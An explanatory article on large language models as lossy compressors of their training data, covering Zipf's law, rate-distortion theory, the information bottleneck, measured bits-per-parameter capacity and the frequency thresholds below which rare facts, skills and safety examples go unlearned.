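# Which rare behaviours and values survive when a model lossily compresses its training data

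## What does it mean to say a model compresses its training data?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Then, in post-training, they use example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. They also add most of its refusals, which are trained responses that decline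 a request.

A model's parameters take up far less space than the text it was trained on. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo2 1B, an openly published model with roughly one billion parameters, learned from four trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model occupies 16 billion bits, or one bit for every 250 tokens. Its capacity, the largest amount of information its parameters can hold about the training data, is lower still, since researchers measure only a few usable bits per parameter. The model therefore cannot hold most of the detail in the text. It will still learn grammar, because every sentence repeats it. It is harder to predict whether it will keep rarer content, such as an obscure fact, an unusual skill, an opinion that few people hold, or a safety example written for a situation that almost never comes up. Many researchers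 describe this as lossy compression, which means storing data in less space than exact recovery needs, so that some of it is permanently lost.

### The long tail

Word counts give an idea of how much of a text is rare. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from the 1960s, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. "Of" is about half as frequent as "the", and "and" somewhat more than a third as frequent. This pattern, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made famous, is called Zipf's law. The frequency of the item at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/r.

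Suppose a million-word text uses 10,000 different words, whose frequencies follow the law exactly. The most common word then appears about 102,000 times and the rarest about 10 times. The top hundred words make up 53% of the text. The 9,000 words below rank 1,000 make up between a fifth and a quarter of it, though each appears about a hundred times or fewer. These words form a long tail, meaning many items that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data.

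Real texts follow Zipf's law only loosely. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English books, and the best version passed a statistical test on a little over 40% of them. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the tokens in model training data are typically Zipf-like, but that randomly generated text would have a similar tail, so the fit is limited evidence about meaning. Theories of how models learn often make the further assumption that facts follow such a curve. For opinions and moral norms, it isn't even obvious what to count.

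### Why predicting text is the same as shortening it

If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, an ideal code can record that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 takes ten. The example below uses invented probabilities for the sentence "The capital of Bhutan is Thimphu" and, for simplicity, treats each word as one token. Model A has learned the fact and model B has not.

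| Token | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| capital | 1/256 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 |
| of | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bhutan | 1/512 | 9 | 1/512 | 9 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Thimphu | 1/2 | 1 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **23** | | **32** |

The sentence takes 256 bits as plain text, at one byte per character. Both models encode it in far fewer bits, and A saves another nine because it has learned the capital.

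A technique called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the real first token, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and so on. After six tokens, the interval under model A is 2⁻²³ wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 23 bits. A receiver who has the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the sentence exactly.

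Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. With base-2 logarithms, this loss is the average code length per token in bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) concludes that developers of language models already train for maximum compression, whether or not they think of it that way.

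### Two senses of compression

That result concerns lossless compression, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about what the parameters contain.

In the first sense, a model is a tool for compressing text, including text it wasn't trained on. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% and recorded speech to 16.4%, better than the specialized formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). These rates leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decompress the data. When the researchers included it, at two bytes per parameter, the total for Llama 2 was about fourteen times the size of the original Wikipedia text.

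Their smaller models show how much compression depends on the training data. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia text, compressed the Wikipedia file to 17.7% of its original size, counting the network's own size. When it was used on images, the resulting files were more than twice as large as the originals. No lossless code can shorten everything, so one that shortens familiar data must lengthen some other data. Unfamiliar data takes more bits, but the receiver still recovers all of it.

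The second sense concerns the parameters alone, with no compressed file beside them: how much of the training set could someone get back from the model? Here the compression is lossy. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, connect the two senses through an old idea, the two-part code. One can describe a dataset X by first describing a model M and then listing whatever M fails to predict:

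K(X) ≤ K(M) + L_M(X) + a constant

K(X) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data X, K(M) is the same for the model M, and L_M(X) is the length of X when M compresses it. A developer who releases a language model releases only M, so the release leaves out whatever the compressed data would have contained.

By rough arithmetic, Llama 2's 8.9% is about 0.7 bits per character. A stretch of 250 tokens is around a thousand characters of English, so it would still need some 700 bits after good prediction, compared with the single bit of parameter storage in the OLMo2 example. Much of the difference is harmless to lose. Pan and colleagues treat the many ways of phrasing the same fact as pure randomness, which a good model has no reason to store. But facts can be lost too. In their account, a model with a limited description length reduces the total description length most by capturing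 syntax first, then widely repeated knowledge, then progressively rarer knowledge, and it leaves out whatever exceeds its capacity.

Compression in the first sense is no direct evidence about compression in the second. A model may assign a sentence high probability, and so a short code, either because it has stored the sentence or because the sentence follows from general patterns.

### Rate, distortion and what may be lost

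Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes what a lossy code can achieve. The rate is the number of bits spent on storing something, and the distortion is the error that remains when someone reconstructs it. To measure distortion one first has to choose a function d(x, x̂) that puts a price on receiving x̂ when the truth was x. The rate-distortion function is then

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂), over all codes whose average distortion is at most D.

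I(X; X̂) is the mutual information between the original and the reconstruction, the number of bits by which knowing one shortens the description of the other. Flierl's lecture slides, *Rate Distortion Theory*, describe R(D) as the lowest achievable bit rate when the average distortion is at most D. R(D) falls as D grows. For example, recording fair coin flips without error takes one bit per flip, but half a bit per flip is enough if 11% of the entries can be wrong.

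Unlike coin flips, rare events can disappear entirely when a small share of errors is allowed. Take a log with one entry per day, in which an alarm rings on 1% of days, and count every wrong entry equally. Perfect storage takes about 0.08 bits per day. If the specification allows 1% of entries to be wrong, the required rate is zero, because one can write "no alarm" for every day without looking at the data. That log stays within the error limit but loses every alarm. If a missed alarm instead counts 100 times as much as a false one, the same log's average distortion rises from 0.01 to 1, far over the limit, and the code has to use bits to record alarms. The data are the same in both cases, so what may be lost depends on how errors are weighted.

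Everyday lossy formats have built-in judgments about which losses matter. The designers of MP3 had human listeners in mind, so the format drops sounds that people cannot hear. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin gives the example of a dog whistle recording, which would probably lose its only information when converted to MP3.

In pretraining, the next-token loss sets the prices. The part of the loss that a better model could remove is a sum over contexts,

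excess loss = Σ f(c) × D(P_c ‖ Q_c),

where f(c) is how often context c occurs, P_c is the true distribution of the next token in that context, Q_c is the model's prediction, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that the wrong prediction costs. In the Bhutan example the gap was nine bits. If the sentence occurs a million times in the data, learning the fact saves nine million bits, and if it occurs three times, 27. *Adam's Law* (2026) builds on the same reasoning when it assumes that models make small errors on frequent tokens, which give a strong training signal, and progressively larger ones in the tail.

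The formula has no term for importance. A sentence about two medicines that nobody should combine counts as much as an equally surprising sentence about a football transfer, and if a thousand websites copy the football sentence, it counts a thousand times as much. Developers can change f(c) by filtering or repeating documents. They can also change how distortion is measured. Conklin describes post-training as redefining distortion, from failing to predict text to failing to produce answers that people prefer. This gives rare but important content another chance to be retained, but content is still weighted by frequency, since some cases are more common than others in the preference data too.

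### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory leaves the choice of distortion measure to the user. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000, derives it from a prediction task. Let X be an input, Y the thing to predict and Z an internal representation of X. The best representation minimizes

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z).

The first term measures what Z retains about the input, and the second measures what it retains about the target. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is near zero, the best representation maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the representation keeps more of the information that helps prediction. Varying β traces the limit on how much a representation can retain about the target for a given amount retained about the input. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky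 proposed that deep networks approach this limit in two phases, first fitting the target and then, over a longer period, discarding input information that doesn't help predict it.

Conklin and colleagues tested the proposal on language models. X is the text before a given point, Y is the text after it, and Z is the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it processes text. They passed 10,000 samples of web text through each model, compared the direction of every activation vector with 100 random reference directions, and used the resulting distribution to compute how much information the activations carried about the surrounding tokens. They call the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z) a model's optimality, which approaches 1 when every bit kept about the preceding text also carries information about the text that follows.

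OLMo2 7B went through both phases. Its information about the target rose early in training. Around when the loss began to flatten, the model started to lose information about the input and move towards the frontier. This slow second phase took up most of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion version completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the frontier.

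The researchers suggest that data of a given complexity may need a minimum number of parameters, and results from other models in the paper are consistent with this. SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on 11 trillion tokens, also failed to approach the frontier. Pythia 1.4B, which is about as small but was trained on only some 300 billion tokens, compressed better than OLMo2 1B. These results suggest that the amount of training data per parameter matters more than size alone, though the Pythia and OLMo2 training recipes also differ in other ways.

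The team then compared 47 models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. Optimality correlated with the scores at r = 0.52. Models that retained less information about individual input tokens tended to score better (r = −0.38), while information about the target alone did not significantly predict scores (r = 0.08). The strongest predictor was preference information (r = 0.76), an estimate of how much a model's activations revealed about which of two answers to a prompt raters had preferred. On the benchmark for following precise instructions, preference information had some predictive value (r = 0.39) and optimality had none (r = 0.07). So what information a model keeps seems to matter, as well as how efficiently it keeps it. However, the 0.76 correlation may be partly due to the preference data, in which the preferred answers were often also the more correct ones.

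The study reveals less about rare content than its title suggests. It measures how a model represents the text it is currently reading, and a model could represent that text very compactly whether its parameters retain many training documents or none. The estimates also rest on sequences of one to four tokens. Most four-token sequences are scarce, which makes their estimates noisy, and sequences absent from the sample drop out of the calculation, so the method is weakest for rare sequences. Nobody can compute the true frontier for natural language at this scale, so the study approximates it with a straight line that is generally looser than the real bound.

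An older dispute concerns whether this kind of compression explains why networks generalize to examples they have not seen. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the two phases in small networks and credited the second with good generalization. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and traced the second phase mainly to the original network's tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, outputs cluster near those two values, and a measurement that sorts them into bins registers a loss of information. With ReLU neurons, whose output has no upper limit, the second phase disappeared. Networks that didn't compress could still generalize, and some that compressed did not. The paper did support part of the theory in modified form. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task,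 the networks discarded information about it, but they did so while fitting the target rather than in a separate phase.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained the earlier measurements in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. In a network with tanh-like neurons and no internal noise, the true mutual information between input and activations is either infinite or constant, so training cannot reduce it. The binned estimate falls because the network moves inputs of the same class close together. They too found evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), however, found compression without tanh-like neurons when the measurement adapted to each network's activity, although only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. Spiridonov,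 Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) summarize the dispute in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* and stress that results depend strongly on the choice of estimator.

The method in *Learning is Forgetting* is a smoothed form of binning, so the clustering explanation probably applies to it too. The language models would then be grouping contexts that call for similar continuations, which still loses distinctions between those contexts. But the correlation between compression and benchmark scores doesn't show that compression improves performance, because good data or a large training budget could produce both.

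### What can happen to a rare item

Neither code length nor the bottleneck determines what happens to a particular fact or norm that appears a few times in the training data. There are four broad possibilities.

The model may memorize a training example, which means keeping exact details that could not be inferred from the other examples. It can then complete a passage word for word, or name Thimphu as the capital of Bhutan.

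The model may absorb a rare item into a general rule. If "winnowed" appears only twice in the training data, the model needs no separate record of it, because the regular past-tense rule produces it. "Smote" is just as rare, but the same rule would produce "smited". Absorption therefore destroys rare exceptions while preserving rare items that fit the common pattern. A model could lose part of a safety example in the same way, by keeping the habit of declining a certain kind of request but losing the condition under which it should help.

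An item can also be stored but hard to elicit. If a third model gives "Thimphu" a probability of 1/64, encoding it takes six bits, compared with ten under model B, which hadn't learned the fact. The third model's parameters therefore hold some information about it. But another city may still be more probable, in which case a person who asks the question gets the wrong answer. A different wording, a few examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) might bring out the right answer.

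The item may also be absent from the parameters, even if it was in the training data. Pan and colleagues expect models to get some facts wrong even when those facts appear many times in the data, if they are still too infrequent for the model's size. A model that has kept the syntax but lost the fact will usually still name a city, so the output won't have an obvious gap. A single wrong answer looks the same whether the fact is missing or merely hard to reach. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the prompt, look at the probabilities or train the model further.

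## How is a model's limited capacity divided between common and rare content?

A model can retain a rare item only if its parameters have room for it, so it helps to know how many bits they can hold. Researchers measure this by training models on randomly generated data, whose information content they can calculate. Real text is a poor test because nobody knows exactly how much information it contains or how much of it follows from general patterns.

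### Counting bits with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, with equal probabilities, so a token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits and a string carries 704. No string helps to predict another, so a model can shorten the strings only by memorizing them. After training a model on N strings, the researchers computed

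memorized bits = 704 × N − the code length of all N strings under the trained model.

They repeated this with larger and larger datasets. Models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond some size the total number of bits memorized stopped rising, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, the full content of about 35,700 strings. Sixteen combinations of depth and width gave between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, and the researchers estimate about 3.6 overall. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training doesn't necessarily find the best possible parameters.

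In the paper's example, a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 training tokens. This is an average, and the bits need not be spread evenly. At the earlier estimate of roughly 3 bits per token for well-predicted text, the model could store about 10 billion tokens word for word, less than 0.1% of the data, if it stored nothing specific about the rest.

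### When real text exceeds capacity

The team then trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing duplicates. To separate memorization from general patterns, the researchers compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text, which stood in for general knowledge of the language. When the smaller model could encode a passage in fewer bits than the larger one, they counted only the difference as memorization.

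Memorization rose as the dataset grew, then fell once the dataset held more information than the model had capacity to store. Predictions on unseen text got worse just before that point and then began to improve, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what passages have in common. With the largest datasets, models given the first 32 tokens of a passage completed it correctly about as often whether or not they had seen it in training, so the remaining correct completions came from general patterns.

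The researchers had removed duplicates, so no passage was more common than any other. The experiment therefore shows that scarce capacity favours shared patterns over individual details, but not how capacity is divided between common and rare content.

A model can also generalize before its capacity is full. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo a prime number. Some of these models learned the general rule straight away, even though they had room to memorize every training answer. Song and Ye explain this by speed, having found that smaller models needed fewer passes through the data to learn the rule than to memorize random answers. Memorization time grew roughly exponentially with the share of capacity that the data would take up. By their fitted formula, filling half of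 a model's capacity takes about 85 times as many passes as filling a tenth.

### Why the estimates differ

The usual figure in 2024 was lower, at about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies that gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each person's details, excluding the name, amount to 47.6 bits. The biographies varied in wording, and the researchers computed stored knowledge from the loss on names and details alone. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

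Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could use this knowledge. They fine-tuned models to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could answer most questions about people whose details they had memorized. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

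Several differences probably explain why Morris and colleagues found 3.6 bits per parameter and Allen-Zhu and Li found 2. Morris and colleagues counted every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain sentence patterns that use up parameters without adding to the count. A model only has to continue a random string from its beginning, but it has to recall a birth date from a name in many different phrasings. The random-string models also trained for longer, processing about two billion strings in total, so they would have seen each string in a dataset of 100,000 about 20,000 times. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate based on quantization (storing each parameter with fewer bits), but Allen-Zhu and Li measured it on 16-bit models and only afterwards checked that it held with 8-bit storage. Neither paper tests these explanations separately. *Incompressible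 Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall, treats the two results as ends of a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Other setups have given figures outside that range. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter for random sequences of zeros and ones, and Song and Ye found about 0.8 for random answers to arithmetic questions. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the random-string method to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. It found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small base model.

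Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, arguing that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They trained one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and required perfect recall. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would mean that capacity grows far faster than the number of parameters. However, this parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every word or name and grew with the data in these experiments. There is also a hard limit, because N random facts, each with m equally likely answers, contain N × log₂ m bits in total, and no set of parameters with fewer bits can hold them all. Better training may raise the usable number of bits per parameter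 by some factor, but a model with one bit of capacity for every few hundred training tokens would still have to lose most of the detail in a large training set.

### How a fixed budget reaches zero for rare items

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) expresses the competition as an inequality in which the information a model's parameters hold about random facts is at most the total they hold minus the part that describes structure, such as grammar. Capacity goes to common structure first, as in Pan and colleagues' account. When capacity is fixed, the best choice can be to store nothing about rare facts, rather than to store them less precisely than common ones.

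Suppose a model must store three numbers. Queries ask for them with frequencies p = 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. With no storage, the best guess for any of the numbers has an average squared error of 1, and every bit spent on a number divides its error by four. If number i gets R_i bits, the average error is

p₁ × 2^(−2R₁) + p₂ × 2^(−2R₂) + p₃ × 2^(−2R₃),

and the task is to make this as small as possible while R₁ + R₂ + R₃ stays within the budget.

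The benefit of a little more storage for a number is proportional to its remaining weighted error, p_i × 2^(−2R_i). If one number had more weighted error left than another, moving storage towards it would reduce the total. In the best solution, therefore, every number that gets any storage ends with the same weighted error, which acts as a cut-off θ:

R_i = ½ log₂(p_i / θ) if p_i is above θ, and R_i = 0 otherwise.

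The budget determines θ. A larger budget lowers it.

| Frequency | Bits at cut-off 0.02 | Remaining error | Bits at cut-off 0.005 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.75 | 0.02 | 3.75 | 0.006 |
| 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 2.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total bits** | **3.83** | | **6.33** | |

When the budget is 3.83 bits, the rarest number gets none of it. Giving it half a bit would reduce its weighted error from 0.01 to 0.005, but taking that half bit from the middle number would raise that number's weighted error from 0.02 to 0.04. The rarest number gets storage only when the budget passes 4.83 bits. Below that point, the model gives the default guess for it, regardless of the true value.

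Weighting errors differently changes the result, as it did with the missed alarms. If an error on the rarest number counted ten times as much, that number would get 0.77 of the same 3.83 bits, more than the middle number.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, prove a similar rule for a simplified neural network. Their network has to learn a mixture of tasks through a layer of limited width, and each task consists of features, some of which matter more to the answer than others. They define a feature's utility as

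utility = the task's frequency × the feature's strength within the task.

A network of width N does best by keeping the N features with the highest utility and dropping the rest. Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 1%. Suppose also that, as in the experiments, each task's second feature is a quarter as strong as its first, its third a ninth as strong, and so on. The ninth feature of the common task then has a utility of 0.9/81, or about 0.011, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of only 0.01. So the network learns nine features of the common task, each weaker than the last, before it learns anything about the rare one. The same could happen to a safety behaviour that matters in 1% of conversations, if training weights all conversations equally.

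### Exposures, junk and overwriting

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when they see each fact 1,000 times in training. With only 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter, even though nothing else in the training data competed with the biographies that contained these facts.

The loss was much larger when useful facts competed with junk for capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. Only one token in eight was useful, so they trained for eight times as long to give every useful fact 100 exposures. The models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk for 100 exposures. They stored a third as much as that baseline after 300 exposures, two-thirds after 600 and about three-quarters after 1,000.

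The junk is unlikely to have filled the model's capacity. In the larger runs, each junk person appeared well under once on average, and the researchers describe what the models learned about them as negligible. The gradual recovery also suggests that the junk slowed learning rather than imposing a fixed limit. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Those people's details come to less than 50,000 bits, so a model can learn them quickly, after which they have little further effect on the parameters.

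Huang and colleagues describe how such interference works. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the current batch. A rare example moves them slightly in one direction, and the many common examples that follow may move them back before the next rare example arrives. This interference stops once the network has learned the common tasks well, because common examples then produce only small updates. A larger network still has spare parameters at that point, so it keeps more of what it learned from the rare example and can build on it the next time.

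To test this, the team varied the gap between rare examples while keeping their total number the same. In the simplified network, narrow versions almost completely lost the rare task between appearances, while wide ones retained it. The team then trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with two invented tasks inserted at controlled frequencies, the lowest being about once in ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they hadn't just memorized answers, because they could also solve new examples. Models did worse when they received 100 examples together every 100 batches than when they received one in every batch. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often fell along the direction that mattered for the inserted task, while in a model with a billion parameters there was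 almost no overlap.

Models learn common content first even when there is nothing to generalize. Nguyen and colleagues gave 100,000 random sequences Zipf-like frequencies, and their models memorized them roughly from most to least common until capacity ran out. However, the rarer sequences that the models memorized needed fewer exposures than the common ones, because the models had become better at memorizing by then. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that was 100 times rarer needed about 25 times fewer exposures. The number of exposures alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model will learn an item.

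### A critical share of the training data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied mixtures closer to real pretraining, in which a small amount of dense factual material competes with ordinary web text. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of invented biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each biography had five attributes, and the sentences and their order changed every time it appeared. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

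The first experiment trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, varying the share r of those tokens that came from 320,000 biographies. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.44%.

| Biographies' share of tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model learned none of the facts at a 10% or 20% share, but two-fifths of them at 40%. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies rose even more abruptly, from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at 40%. With the share fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero as model size increased, then climbed to over 60%. Validation loss, which can register partial learning, also changed abruptly, so the pattern isn't an artefact of counting only exact answers.

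The 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share still had close to zero accuracy even after its training run was extended to 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the original length. By then each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, three times the number of exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached their full 2 bits per parameter. A 410-million-parameter model at the same share also learned almost nothing after about 200 appearances of each biography.

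A lack of space alone can't explain this. Each biography's attributes contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain around 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model could hold 140 million bits, more than nine times as much, but the model used its capacity for the web text.

Thresholds can apply to rare general rules as well as to lists of unrelated facts. The researchers replaced every document containing the word "slope" in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Accuracy again jumped at a critical share of these examples and at a critical model size. One of the successful models was trained on fewer than 5% of the possible problems but answered 60% of randomly chosen ones correctly, so it must have learned a procedure. In another task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a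 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples.

### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing a trained model to a knapsack packed with the goods worth most per kilogram. The model's capacity is the knapsack's weight limit, and an item's worth is how much it reduces the average loss.

They consider an ideal learner that reaches the lowest possible loss while storing at most M bits about its data. Suppose first that the data consist only of random facts, each appearing with frequency p, and that all of the answers together contain H bits. The lowest achievable loss is then

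F(M) = C + p × max(H − M, 0),

where C is the loss that remains when the learner knows every fact. The loss falls by the same amount, p, for each bit stored until no facts are left. In this situation knowledge grows in proportion to capacity, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for models trained on biographies alone.

In a mixture, facts make up a share r of the data and web text makes up 1 − r. A bit spent on facts now reduces the overall loss by r × p. A bit spent on web text reduces it by (1 − r) times the slope of the web-text loss, meaning the improvement that one more bit brings. This slope is steep at first, because the first bits capture patterns that occur everywhere, and it flattens as the learner moves on to less useful ones. The learner should therefore spend everything on web text until the slope has fallen to

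r × p / (1 − r).

M₀ is the capacity at which this happens. The paper's Theorem 4.3 shows that the learner does no better than guessing on the facts when M is at most M₀, and learns every fact when M is at least M₀ + H. (The full statement allows for stretches where the slope is constant.) Between those two sizes, all additional capacity goes to the facts. For example, if M₀ were 100 million bits and the facts contained 15 million, a learner with 100 million bits would learn none of them and one with 115 million would learn them all. Increasing r or p lowers M₀, which is why the same jump appears when developers change the mixture instead of the model.

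In the example with three numbers, the first bit used on an item was the most valuable, so an item just above the cut-off received only a little storage. Here, every bit used on a fact is equally valuable, so once facts become worth storing at all, the model does best to store them completely.

### What a larger model gains

To predict where the threshold lies, Gu and colleagues add the assumption that the web-text loss follows a power law in capacity,

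web-text loss = C + A × M^(−α),

with constants A and α. Experiments on pretraining usually find a curve of about this shape. Its slope is αA × M^(−(α+1)). Setting this equal to r × p / (1 − r), and treating 1 − r as nearly constant because r is small, gives

threshold frequency ∝ M^(−(α+1)).

A model of a given size does not learn a fact whose frequency in the whole training mixture is below a certain threshold. This threshold frequency falls faster than model size grows because a larger model has more capacity and has also already learned the most valuable patterns in the web text, so using another bit of capacity on that text helps less.

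The researchers tested the prediction on 10,000 biographies divided into 100 groups, with frequencies that fell steeply from one group to the next. Biographies made up 1% of the training tokens. For each model size, they found the most common group in which accuracy was below 80%. They fitted the power law to the loss on web text and obtained α ≈ 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152.

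A model ten times larger should therefore learn facts that are about 19 times rarer (10^1.283) according to the theory, or about 14 times rarer (10^1.152) according to the measurement. To learn facts that are ten times rarer, a model would need to be about six times as large according to the theory, or about seven times as large according to the measurement.

These gains can't continue at that rate forever. If facts follow Zipf's law, a threshold 14 times lower lets in about 14 times as many facts, but the model has only ten times the capacity. The formula can hold only while facts take up a small part of the model. Once they take up a large part, they compete for capacity with each other as well as with the web text, and the threshold should fall more slowly.

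Mentions of real facts in the training data are hard to count, so the team used visits to Wikipedia pages as a substitute. They tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. The relationship was roughly a power law, though its slope differed between families. A curve fitted to 30 models also predicted the popularity thresholds of the OLMo models well, but it is too imprecise to be very informative about an individual model. When the team used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

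### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem describes an optimal learner and has no term for training time, but training time mattered in the experiments. Above a 40% share, the number of steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share. At a 25% share, it needed more than twice as many steps as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted. Some facts may therefore be worth storing in theory but take impractically long to learn.

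Interference could produce the same flat line near zero. If a small model loses each biography before that biography appears again, 3,000 appearances may achieve no more than 30. The two explanations differ on whether the spacing of examples matters. The knapsack argument depends only on overall frequency, so clustered examples should be learned as well as evenly spaced ones, but Huang and colleagues found that clustering made learning worse. Real training probably involves both effects. Adding parameters helps with either one, so an experiment that only compares model sizes can't distinguish them.

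The theorem also assumes that all facts are equally frequent and independent, though they may differ in length. A birth date contains about 15 bits and a university about 8, but learning the date reduces the loss proportionally more, so both have the same threshold in theory. In practice, the 70-million-parameter model at a 40% share recalled 17% of birth dates and 41% of universities, partly because a date counts as correct only if the day, month and year are all right. Real collections such as Wikipedia mix facts of very different frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues expect the sudden jump to blur for such a collection as a whole, while each fact keeps its own threshold. They therefore suggest keeping fewer facts or restating them more compactly, so that each remaining fact appears more often without increasing its dataset's share of the mixture.

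Finally, the theorem assumes that the facts and the web text contain no information about each other. This is realistic for invented people but not for most rare content. An obscure historical figure may also appear on ordinary web pages, which adds exposures. A rare skill or refusal may follow mostly from a common rule, as "winnowed" does, which leaves fewer bits to store. Such content should survive at lower frequencies than a random birth date, but exceptions like "smote" would not.

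## Which rare facts and skills does a model learn?

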